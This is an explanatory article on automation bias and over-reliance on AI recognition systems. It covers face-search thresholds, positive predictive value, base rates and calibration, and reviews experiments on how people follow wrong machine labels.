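# Over-trust in automated recognition systems: how people and institutions come to rely on AI classifiers, and how to keep that reliance in proportion

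## Recognition systems, reliance and automation bias

A camera above a front door detects movement and notifies the owner, who is at work, that a parcel has arrived. She could check a still picture with one tap, but she does not. The notifications have been right before, so she plans her evening on the assumption that the parcel is on the step. It probably is, but the camera may have filmed a neighbour's shopping bag, or the courier may have noticed the wrong house number and taken the parcel away again.

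The software behind the notification is a recognition system, which assigns a label, identity or description to an image, a video or a similar signal. Other recognition systems detect guns, tumours or pedestrians, or identify people by their faces. People and institutions often act on the outputs without examining the picture themselves, which saves a lot of time when the output is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 publication from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes harms that can result when it is wrong, ranging from false legal accusations to death.

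### From picture to score to label

Face recognition is a useful example because vendors and testers have explained plainly how it works. *Rekognition face matching*, a 2024 guide from Amazon Web Services to its own service, describes four steps. The software finds the face in the picture. It crops the face and turns it upright. It converts the crop into a list of numbers, which engineers call a face vector, template or embedding. Then it compares that list with the list from another picture and returns a similarity score between 0 and 100.

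After those steps, the customer still has to decide whether the two pictures show the same person, either by having someone look or by choosing a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match or sends an alert. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US standards institute NIST, treats the threshold as the way a system's owner carries out a policy. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms (reports of something that is not there) but more misses (failures to report something that is). AWS gives 95 as an example threshold for checking identities and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos, where light and pose vary more and nobody has much reason to fool the software.

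The score is generally not the probability that a match is right, though a customer could easily read it that way when AWS itself writes of a "99% threshold". Its scale also varies between algorithms. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, with several algorithms. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave 0.4118, a strong match, since fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match the photographs. Another 2014 algorithm gave 2521, a score that nearly half of all comparisons between different people would reach. Even within one algorithm, the meaning of a score depends on the size of the collection searched. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that searches of larger collections tend to produce higher scores, because a larger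 collection contains more people who look alike.

The doorbell owner would like to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of the system's positive outputs that are correct in a given setting. The owner can't get this from a score alone, because it also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among all the cases the system examines.

Recognition systems perform several tasks, and the kind of mistake they make depends on the task. Classification assigns a label to a whole picture, usually from a fixed list, so it may give a listed label to a picture of something that isn't on the list. Detection finds objects within a picture and marks where they are; the parcel alert and a car's pedestrian warning both rely on it. Face verification compares two faces, such as a traveller's face and the one in a passport photograph. Face search compares one face with a whole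 gallery, which may hold millions. A false match in a face search, where the system reports two different people as one, can attach a real person's name to something a stranger did. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text, describe a scene in free sentences. Their descriptions usually come without a score, so a reader has little except the wording to judge them by, and a wrong description may be just as fluent as a correct one.

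The owner of a face search system also chooses whether it accepts the best match automatically, which Grother calls "lights out", or returns a candidate list, a ranked set of similar faces, for a person to judge. In his worked example, the list has eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With the threshold at zero, a reviewer may look through all eight, and the system returns such a list even if the right person is not in the gallery. Raising the threshold to 3.0 leaves only the top candidate for the reviewer to see and excludes one that scored 2.998.

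In human review, a person is meant to confirm or reject an output before anyone acts on it, but not every output is reviewed. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe a setting, for images in general, that sends reviewers only the predictions below a chosen confidence threshold. This is a sensible way to limit reviewers' work, but it means they don't see mistakes with high confidence scores.

Face recognition systems can be very accurate. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people, and current algorithms ranked it first even when the search photograph showed him in full profile. He says that face search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time, provided that the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the picture and its quality is tolerable. Twins are still difficult to tell apart, and very small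 images also cause problems. A face only 32 pixels by 24 can get a high match score against a stranger's. Accuracy therefore depends as much on how a product is used as on the product itself. AWS tells customers to expect different error rates from well-lit phone selfies and from a blurry doorway camera, even with the same software. Someone who sees only the name or the alert cannot tell what the conditions were.

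### From the cockpit to the classifier

Much of the early work on over-reliance concerned aircraft. Airlines and regulators had automated cockpits to reduce human error, and in the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka investigated whether automation was also causing errors. Skitka's report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes two kinds. An omission error happens when people overlook a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when people follow a wrong directive or warning, either without checking it against other information or despite contradictory information. The doorbell owner who drives home early for a parcel that is not there has made a commission error. If a parcel sits in the rain because no notification came, that is an omission error, which is probably harder to guard against because a missing alert does not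 look like an output. Omission errors also seem to involve more than inattention, since in one of Skitka's experiments, students with an automated monitor missed more of the events it failed to announce than students who had no monitor.

*Automation bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gave the definition that later writers quote. It def ​ines automation bias as the omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The idea is that people use the cue as a mental short cut, which saves them the effort of searching for information themselves. More recent definitions describe the tendency instead of the errors. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while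 discounting information that contradicts them, and reports evidence of it in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. This definition is more useful because a person can have the habit for months before a wrong output leads to an error. Automation bias, then, is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available evidence, including one's own perception.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley placed over-reliance within a wider scheme of misuse, disuse and abuse. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing automation. It is commonly caused by frequent false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored the base rate when they traded false alarms against misses. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks, without due regard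 for how well people will perform them. An owner who mutes doorbell notifications after a week of false ones has gone from misuse to disuse, and whoever set the threshold may be at fault in both cases.

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, used trust to explain why people misuse or disuse automation. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their model, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust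 shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances permit.

People do not always rely on the machines they trust. An operator may trust a machine and still do the job by hand because engaging the automation takes too long. People also rely on systems they don't much trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to tell whether someone trusts a system, since a camera owner who doesn't open the picture it sends may trust the camera or may be busy.

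Over-trust and distrust are attitudes, while over-reliance and under-reliance are behaviours. Over-trust is believing a system is more reliable than it is, and distrust is believing it is less reliable than it is. Over-reliance is acting on a system's outputs more than their accuracy warrants. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct outputs that would have improved the decision. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperforms them.

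Lee and See call the match between trust and capability *calibration*, and they refine it with two further concepts. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a camera works well by day and badly at night, but its owner trusts it about equally at both times, her trust has poor resolution, even if her overall opinion of the camera is fair. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or component. It matters because a camera's record of detecting parcels is no reason to trust it to identify faces.

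Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, commonly means monitoring a system too loosely, so that people detect fewer malfunctions than they would if they were doing the task by hand. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, found that researchers disagree about whether the two are distinct, and chose to treat them as one. There is some reason to distinguish them, since a person can monitor a system attentively and still give its answer too much weight.

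### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak and strong forms of automation bias, which Skitka's account of commission errors groups together. In the weak form, a person follows an output, or the absence of one, without consulting evidence within reach that contradicts it. In the strong form, she has attended to that evidence and follows the output anyway. Suppose the owner gets a phone alert about a parcel on the step, but the step is empty. She shows weak bias if she relies on the alert without opening the picture. She shows strong bias if she opens it, sees a bare step and concludes from the alert that the parcel must be just out of frame.

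Both forms require contradictory evidence that the person could actually use. Jovchevski and colleagues count only information that someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise as contradictory if they applied themselves. Evidence that nobody could reach without unreasonable effort does not count. The same wrong action can therefore be automation bias in one setting but not in another. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction is biased if his instruments visibly contradict it, but has merely received bad information if they don't. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. A reviewer with a few seconds for each case may approve everything, but the blame then falls mainly on whoever arranged the work, which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley meant by abuse.

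When the person could have checked the evidence, the two forms of bias call for different criticism. Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak bias as negligence. The person meant no harm, but her role required her to look, and in a high-stakes setting her failure to do so exposed others to an avoidable risk. They call strong bias epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of where it comes from. In their example, a radiologist's software classifies a lung nodule as benign. He sees irregular, spiky edges, knows that the patient smoked heavily, and judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but he discharges the patient without follow-up. He did look at the evidence. But if he explains that the software is usually right, he has only given a reason for trusting the software, when he was included in the process to provide reasons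 that concern this patient.

Deferring to a machine may not always be a bias. It seems rational when a person has little confidence in her own judgement and good grounds for thinking the machine does better. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration depends on how well trust fits what the system can do, not on self-confidence. They describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant is creditworthy, but accepts a system's high-risk label even though he knows its data underrepresent people with that kind of irregular income. The example is persuasive, but that is because the officer already knew about this gap in the data. They also propose judging calibration by whether decisions turn out correct. That test works only over many cases, since a person who defers for excellent reasons will still sometimes be wrong. And even if confidence is irrelevant, the person's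 own accuracy surely matters, because deferring improves a decision only if the machine is more accurate than the person on that kind of case.

Jovchevski and colleagues still accept that deference may be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people cannot verify, or could verify only by spending an unreasonable amount of time. The doorbell owner is in a similar position on a smaller scale, since checking would take her a few seconds and skipping the check will usually do her no harm. The position is different for a school guard with an alert about a gun, or a detective with a name at the top of a candidate list, because other people bear the consequences of their mistakes. Calibrated scepticism would suit all of them. It means doubting and checking an output in proportion to its chance of being wrong and the harm if it is. A glance at the picture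 is sometimes enough, but some cases require corroboration, which is evidence for the conclusion that does not depend on the system's output, such as a courier's own record of the delivery. It is difficult to say when relying on a recognition system is reasonable.

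## What a match score or an alert actually tells you

Suppose a doorbell camera films a box-shaped object on a step at dusk. The software gives the label "package" a score of 0.71 and the label "bag" a score of 0.24. The threshold is 0.60, so the software keeps "package", drops "bag", and sends the message "Package delivered" to the owner's phone.

The owner cannot tell from this message that a bag was the second choice or that the light was poor, and the message would have read the same with a score of 0.99. The word "delivered" also implies more than the software detected. It found a package-like object in a picture but had no information about whose it was or whether it would stay there. If the score had been 0.59, she would have received no message, just as when the step is empty.

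In *Camera and doorbell alerts*, a help page for Nest cameras, Google warns that cameras may detect packages only at a shorter distance in the dark, that a T-shirt with a picture of a dog might trigger an animal alert, and that the software can mistake a crawling person for a pet. Owners can choose which kinds of event they are alerted to, but the settings Google describes do not include a score or a threshold. Some models send a zoomed-in preview with the alert.

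### How often a positive output is right

Working out the positive predictive value takes three numbers. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of events containing the target that trigger an alert. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of events without the target that trigger one anyway. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all events that contain the target. Then:

**Positive predictive value = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))**

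The top line is the number of correct alerts, and the bottom line is the total number of alerts. The three cases below use invented numbers and assume that the rates stay the same from one event to the next.

Suppose a camera that sends parcel alerts detects 95% of parcels and gives a false alarm in 5% of events without one, and that 20% of events involve a parcel. In 1,000 events there are 200 parcels, which produce 190 alerts, and the other 800 events produce 40 false ones. So 190 of 230 alerts are right, or about 83%. The absence of an alert is even more reliable, since only 10 of the 770 events without one involve a parcel. But if the camera detects only half of the parcels after dark and the other rates stay the same, alerts are then right about 71% of the time, and nearly 12% of events without an alert involve a parcel.

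*A weapon alert.* This system also detects 95% of its targets, and its false alarm rate is only 0.1%, a fiftieth of the doorbell's. But only one event in 100,000 involves a gun. In 10 million events, the 100 guns produce 95 correct alerts, and the remaining events produce about 10,000 false ones, so about 1% of alerts are right. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the system detects 95% of guns and ignores 99.9% of harmless events. For even half of the alerts to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold. An alert raises the probability of a gun almost a thousandfold, so somebody should certainly look at the picture, but it is a poor reason to assume that there is a gun.

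If the police compare a picture of a culprit with 10 million faces, and the false match rate is one in a million per comparison, a search returns about 10 false matches. If the culprit is in the database in half of all searches, and the system finds him in 90% of those, a search also returns an average of 0.45 correct matches. A given match is therefore right about 4% of the time (0.45 out of 10.45). This assumes that the system returns every face above the threshold and that the match in question is no more likely than the others to be right. A reviewer would do better by starting at the top of the list, where the right face usually is if the system has found it. But even if the culprit always ranked first when found, the top candidate would be right in only 45% of searches, because nearly all the other searches would return only false matches.

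A vendor cannot give one positive predictive value that holds for every customer, because the value depends on the base rate where the product is used. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), a test of face recognition in video, notes that the ways applications differ include the prior probability that the person is present, the cost of an error, and whether a human examiner will review the outputs.

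### Why a search returns somebody

A face search with no threshold returns candidates even when the culprit is not in the gallery, because some face is always the most similar. NIST calls a search with the threshold at zero "investigation" and one with a higher threshold "identification". A police force might reasonably prefer an investigation search, which is less likely to miss a culprit who has aged or turned his head. But the fact that such a search returns a top candidate is no evidence that the culprit is in the gallery.

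The wrong faces that a search returns also look more like the person sought as the gallery grows. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested how this affects witnesses. They showed participants pictures of a "suspect", then a lineup of six photographs. In some lineups, they replaced the suspect with the most similar other person a face recognition model found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images, and kept the other five photographs the same. Participants were more likely to make a wrong identification, and were more confident in it, when the lookalike came from a larger gallery. The suspects were a small number of African-American men from one mugshot collection, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other groups. But the direction of the effect is what one would expect, and police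 galleries are far larger than 24,000 images. A witness who picks out the top candidate does not fully corroborate the match, because the software chose that face for its resemblance to the culprit. Argueta and colleagues list several wrongful arrests, including that of Robert Dillon, in which a witness made a mistaken identification from such a lineup.

### What "93% match" means

A similarity score describes how alike two lists of numbers are. A score of 93 out of 100 is easy to misread as a 93% chance that the police have the right man. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) cites a media investigation in which officers referred to an unverified match as a "100% match". The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that British police use to search their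 national database, included a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but their scores against each other fell within the range typical for two pictures of the same person. An innocent twin of a suspect could therefore score very high.

Forensic statisticians can turn a score into evidence by calculating a likelihood ratio, which *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) illustrates with simulated fingerprints. The ratio is the probability of getting the score if both prints came from the same finger, divided by the probability of getting it if they came from different fingers. To update the odds that the prints came from the same finger, one multiplies the odds before the comparison by this ratio. The ratio depends partly on the assumptions used to estimate the two probabilities, and several sets of assumptions can be plausible.

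The invented face search shows why those earlier odds matter. A match above the threshold has a probability of 0.9 for the culprit and one in a million for anyone else, so the likelihood ratio is 900,000. Before the search, each person in the database had a one in 20 million chance of being the culprit, since there was a 50% chance that the culprit was among the 10 million people in it. Multiplying those odds by 900,000 still gives only about 4%, the same answer as before. If the police also learn that one of the matched men lives near the scene and was seen there that evening, the odds for him may rise a great deal, which is why corroboration is valuable.

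Even if we knew for certain who the man in the picture was, that would not prove him guilty, because he may have been a customer who left before the theft.

### Calibrated scores

A score can serve as a probability if somebody has checked it against outcomes and adjusted it. Engineers call a score calibrated when outputs with a score of 80% turn out to be right about 80% of the time, outputs with a score of 60% about 60% of the time, and so on. (Lee and See's calibration concerned people's trust, and a person can trust a badly calibrated score.)

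The *expected calibration error* is a common measure of how far a system's scores differ from its actual accuracy. To calculate it, one groups outputs with similar scores, finds the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting them by group size. Suppose a camera sends 100 alerts. Sixty score 95%, and 51 of these (85%) are right. The other forty score 70%, and 30 of these (75%) are right. The gaps are 10 points and 5 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The camera's owner should trust the 95% alerts somewhat less than their score suggests and the 70% alerts slightly more.

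A score with a low calibration error isn't necessarily useful. If 80% of a system's alerts are right and it gives every alert a score of 80%, the expected calibration error is zero, but the scores don't help anyone decide which alerts to check.

Calibration also depends on the base rate, which is probably the more serious problem in practice. If developers calibrate a gun detector on pictures of which half contain guns, a score of 90% means odds of nine to one. Since the odds were even to begin with, the evidence in the picture has a likelihood ratio of 9. At a school where one event in 100,000 involves a gun, the same score means odds of 9 to 100,000, or less than one chance in 10,000, even if the guns and harmless objects look just as they did in the calibration pictures. The developers could correct for this if they knew the school's base rate, but a customer who sees only "90%" can't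 tell whether they did.

### Descriptions without a score

Vision-language models leave out even this flawed number. Such a model writes a description piece by piece, calculating probabilities for the possible next words at each step. Suppose it gives 55% to "package" and 45% to "shopping bag" when it describes the object on the step. The owner reads "A package is sitting by the door", just as they would have if the split had been 99 to 1. The word "package" then influences the rest of the description. The model may go on to mention a shipping label because packages usually have one, and the extra detail makes the description more convincing.

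Developers could display those word probabilities, but they would be hard to interpret. A low figure may only mean that the model divided its probability between "package", "parcel" and "box", rather than that the object was unclear. A model can also write "possibly a package", which helps if it writes "possibly" more often when it is wrong, but readers can only find that out by checking many of its descriptions. With a detector, someone can count how often alerts above 0.9 were right. The owner of a camera that writes descriptions has no threshold to raise to get fewer, more reliable ones.

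### Accuracy in good pictures and bad ones

The worked cases took the detection and false alarm rates as given. In practice these rates usually come from a test, and they change with the type of picture, as NIST's face recognition results for October and November 2026 show. The trade publication Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* compares the leading algorithms at thresholds that allow one false match per million comparisons. These algorithms wrongly reject about 0.15% of genuine travellers when comparing visa photographs with pictures taken at a border crossing, but close to 4% at self-service kiosks, where people may not face the camera and the light varies. This difference is far wider than any gap between the top ten vendors. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale in latest NIST*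 reports similar variation for a single algorithm from the French company Idemia, which missed 0.05% of people in searches with front-facing mugshots, 0.55% with webcam pictures and 7.50% with profiles.

Algorithms also miss more people as the gallery grows. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that only 0.3% of searches for absent people return a false match, then measures how often the algorithm misses people who are in the gallery. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* reports that in the results of September 4, 2026, the median algorithm missed 0.61% with 640,000 people in the gallery and 10.34% with 12 million. This is probably because the threshold has to rise to exclude the closer lookalikes in a larger gallery, and the higher threshold also excludes more of the right people. Grother's success in finding his own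 portrait among 12 million others doesn't contradict this, since the right face only had to rank first in that search. Better algorithms are affected less, but one from the Chinese company SenseTime still went from missing 0.07% at three million to 1.95% at 12 million.

The National Physical Laboratory measured the trade-off for a system that police use. It tested an algorithm from the company Cognitec with pictures of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 custody images. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but these were all searches for people who were in the gallery. The first three columns below give the laboratory's results at different thresholds. The last two come from applying the predictive-value formula to those results, assuming that the person is in the gallery in one search out of two or in one out of ten. In these two columns, a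 search counts as right if it returns the right person, even if it also returns wrong faces.

| Threshold | People in the gallery whom the search found | Searches for absent people that returned a false match | Right, if 1 in 2 is in the gallery | Right, if 1 in 10 is in the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 97% | 80% |
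| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 88% | 46% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 75% | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds less than one extra person per hundred but makes false matches twelve times as common. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that at the setting the police use, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery. It does not give the false match rate at that setting, and the table shows how much that rate can vary among thresholds that all find about 99% of people or more. The Home Office says officers must treat results as intelligence and look for corroboration before they act.

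The rate of false matches also differed widely between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who were not in the gallery returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. If one in ten of the people searched for is in the gallery, a match at this threshold is right more than 99% of the time for white people and about 53% of the time for Black women. However, the test gallery held roughly equal numbers of each group, and most false candidates come from the same group as the person in the picture. A real custody database contains far fewer Black women than white men, which probably narrows the difference. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and says it can run at settings with no significant variation between groups.

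Results in police work will probably be worse than in this test, for two reasons. The national database holds about 19 million images, roughly a hundred times as many as the test gallery, so the same threshold should let through more lookalikes. And the volunteers' photographs were mostly good, with faces in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police also search with stills from CCTV, dashcams and doorbells.

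The evidence on how poor picture quality affects false matches is mixed. Cuellar and colleagues degraded computer-generated faces step by step and searched for them in a gallery of 167. Misses rose as the pictures became blurrier or lost resolution, but false matches were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality, apparently because blurring lowers every score, including those of the wrong people. Low contrast and excessive brightness did produce many false matches. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, notes instead that serious blur or very low resolution can increase false matches in searches, and Grother's example of a tiny face with a high score against a stranger is consistent with that. Cuellar's experiment is weak evidence that blur protects innocent people in a gallery of millions, because its small gallery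 held few potential lookalikes and it kept one threshold throughout, and blur can't protect them if the police apply no threshold.

It would help if software could recognise when a picture is too poor to use. Biometric Update's *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* describes several attempts. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that faces smaller than about 8 pixels by 8 can hold too little detail for reliable matching. Above that size, the tools that rate image quality predict failures rather poorly. The UN refugee agency tested one of these tools on 32 million images and found that a quality cut-off would have rejected nearly a quarter of its current enrolment photographs, about 90% of which were good enough for face recognition. NIST planned to reopen its search tests on November 30, 2026 with a wider range of cameras and image quality and longer gaps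 between photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. The results should give a better idea of performance in ordinary conditions, though a customer will still need to test the software on pictures from her own cameras.

### Base-rate neglect

Even when people know the base rate, they often give it too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. If a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for this figure often give the 80% detection rate instead.

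In their own experiment, von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when the AI has a similar fault. Developers often train a system on data in which a rare thing is common, because otherwise the data would contain too few examples of it. This is one form of *class imbalance*, and it can lead the system to report the rare thing too often. The researchers built two models that diagnosed a cold, influenza or dengue fever from lists of symptoms. They trained one on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. The second model was right 95% of the time on its training data but only 73% on a balanced test set, where the first scored 82%. Forty-six members of the public then diagnosed 60 invented patients with each model. They had read that colds were extremely common and dengue very rare in Europe. For each patient, they gave an answer, saw the model's advice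 and could then change their answer.

At first, the participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they were not neglecting its base rate, although they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Advice from the balanced model reduced the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold by about a fifth. Advice from the unbalanced model raised those odds by more than half, making them twice as high as balanced advice would have. Dengue also became more common over time in the answers people gave before seeing the unbalanced model's advice, which suggests that they had learned to favor dengue from the model.

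But participants sometimes rejected the models' advice. When their first answer was wrong and the model's advice was right, they switched to it only 12% of the time on average with the unbalanced model, compared with 55% with the balanced one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 75% of the time with the unbalanced model and 58% with the balanced one. So they seem to have noticed something was wrong with the unbalanced model and rejected much of its good advice along with the bad.

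The setting was artificial in ways that affect the results. The experimenters chose cases so that each model was wrong half the time, which would make people suspicious. The three diseases also appeared about equally often, contrary to the base rates in the instructions, so choosing dengue fairly often was less of a mistake than it would be in a European clinic. Participants did not look at pictures either. Still, the combination of results is plausible, because a person can reject a system's advice in individual cases while gradually coming to believe that the diagnoses it often gives are common.

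## What people do when the machine's label is wrong: the experiments

Von Felten and colleagues asked for a diagnosis before showing the model's advice, which matters because a person can agree with a machine without relying on it. If a camera labels an object as a parcel and its owner agrees, she may have trusted the label or judged from the picture herself. Even when both are wrong, the label may not have caused her mistake, since a shopping bag in bad light can look like a parcel to someone who has had no advice.

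An experiment can avoid this problem by asking for one judgement before the advice and another after it. Suppose someone judges whether each of 100 pictures shows a parcel, and the system advising her is wrong about 20 of them. The numbers below are invented.

| First judgement | System's advice | Cases | Final judgement right | Final judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
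| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Her final answers agree with the system in 85 cases, but in 70 of those she had given the same answer before she saw the advice. We can measure her reliance only in the 30 cases where the advice contradicted her. In ten of them she was right and the system was wrong, and she gave up the right answer three times. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) defines the commission-error rate as the share of correct first answers that become wrong after wrong advice. Here it is 30%. The matching rate for under-reliance is the share of wrong first answers that she keeps despite correct advice, which is 8 out of 20, or 40%. So she ignores good advice more often than she follows bad advice. The advice still raises her score from 70 to 79,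 though she would have scored 80 by accepting all of it.

These three mistakes amount to 30% of the cases in which wrong advice followed a correct first answer, 15% of all cases with wrong advice, and 3% of all cases. Published rates of automation bias differ in which of these three totals they use, so a rate of 7% in one study may reflect worse behaviour than a rate of 18% in another.

Asking for a first judgement may also change how people behave. They may defend the answer they have just given, or they may have looked harder than usual before giving it. The method is also poorly suited to studying omission errors, because participants have already examined every picture before the system fails to flag one. Some experimenters therefore show the advice together with the picture and compare the results with readings of the same pictures without advice.

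### Planes, faces and tables of figures

Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a plane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five planes and got an average of 2.65 right, hardly better than guessing. Then they judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the plane's features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst. The adviser was described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

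Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was fully trained, they switched most often for the human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn also measured how much each person knew about AI and how much they had used it. The estimated chance of switching after the AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know a little about AI. But these estimates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The advice was right half the time, so for people who were nearly guessing, a switch was about as likely to help as to harm. The people most likely to switch may therefore not be the ones the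 advice misled most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked separately at wrong advice, and only on the easier planes, where participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI, they found that the public switched to the wrong answer after 18.2% of the AI's wrong advice and the cadets after 8.3%. (The paper's figures of 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.) These rates understate how often people gave up a right answer, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong. If first answers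 were right as often as in the practice rounds, which was 52% of the time for the public and 77% for the cadets, then the public gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI contradicted them and the cadets about a tenth.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that people discount good advice more readily than they accept bad advice. This is hard to believe as reported. The figures are again shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and only about half of those rounds had correct advice, so both groups would have had to reject about nine-tenths of it. The count apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The comparison between the two groups on wrong advice is sounder, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference,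 because the cadets were much better at the task and took part in 2025, three years after the public.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people whether faces were real or AI-generated. Each person judged 80 faces, half of them synthetic, next to guidance that was wrong for half of the faces. Some participants believed the guidance came from other people, and the rest believed it came from an AI. The researchers did not ask participants to judge the faces before seeing the guidance, but in an earlier experiment, people without guidance got about 72% of these faces right. The published averages imply that participants agreed with the guidance on about 30 of the 40 faces where it was right and about 17 of the 40 where it was wrong. Without guidance, they would probably have got about 11 of those 40 wrong,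 so the wrong guidance misled them on perhaps six faces, while the right guidance helped them on only one or two. The comparison is loose because the 72% baseline comes from different people.

Accepting an AI's label is often less work than correcting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied how much work a correction took. They had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The job resembles that of annotators who correct a recognition system's labels, although it involved tables instead of photographs. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and the others only had to mark it.

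The people with the extra work marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more errors, as one would expect if they were saving effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have discouraged mistaken objections about as much as justified ones, although the paper's summary emphasises the errors that people let through. The kind of error had a much larger effect. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the accounting rules.

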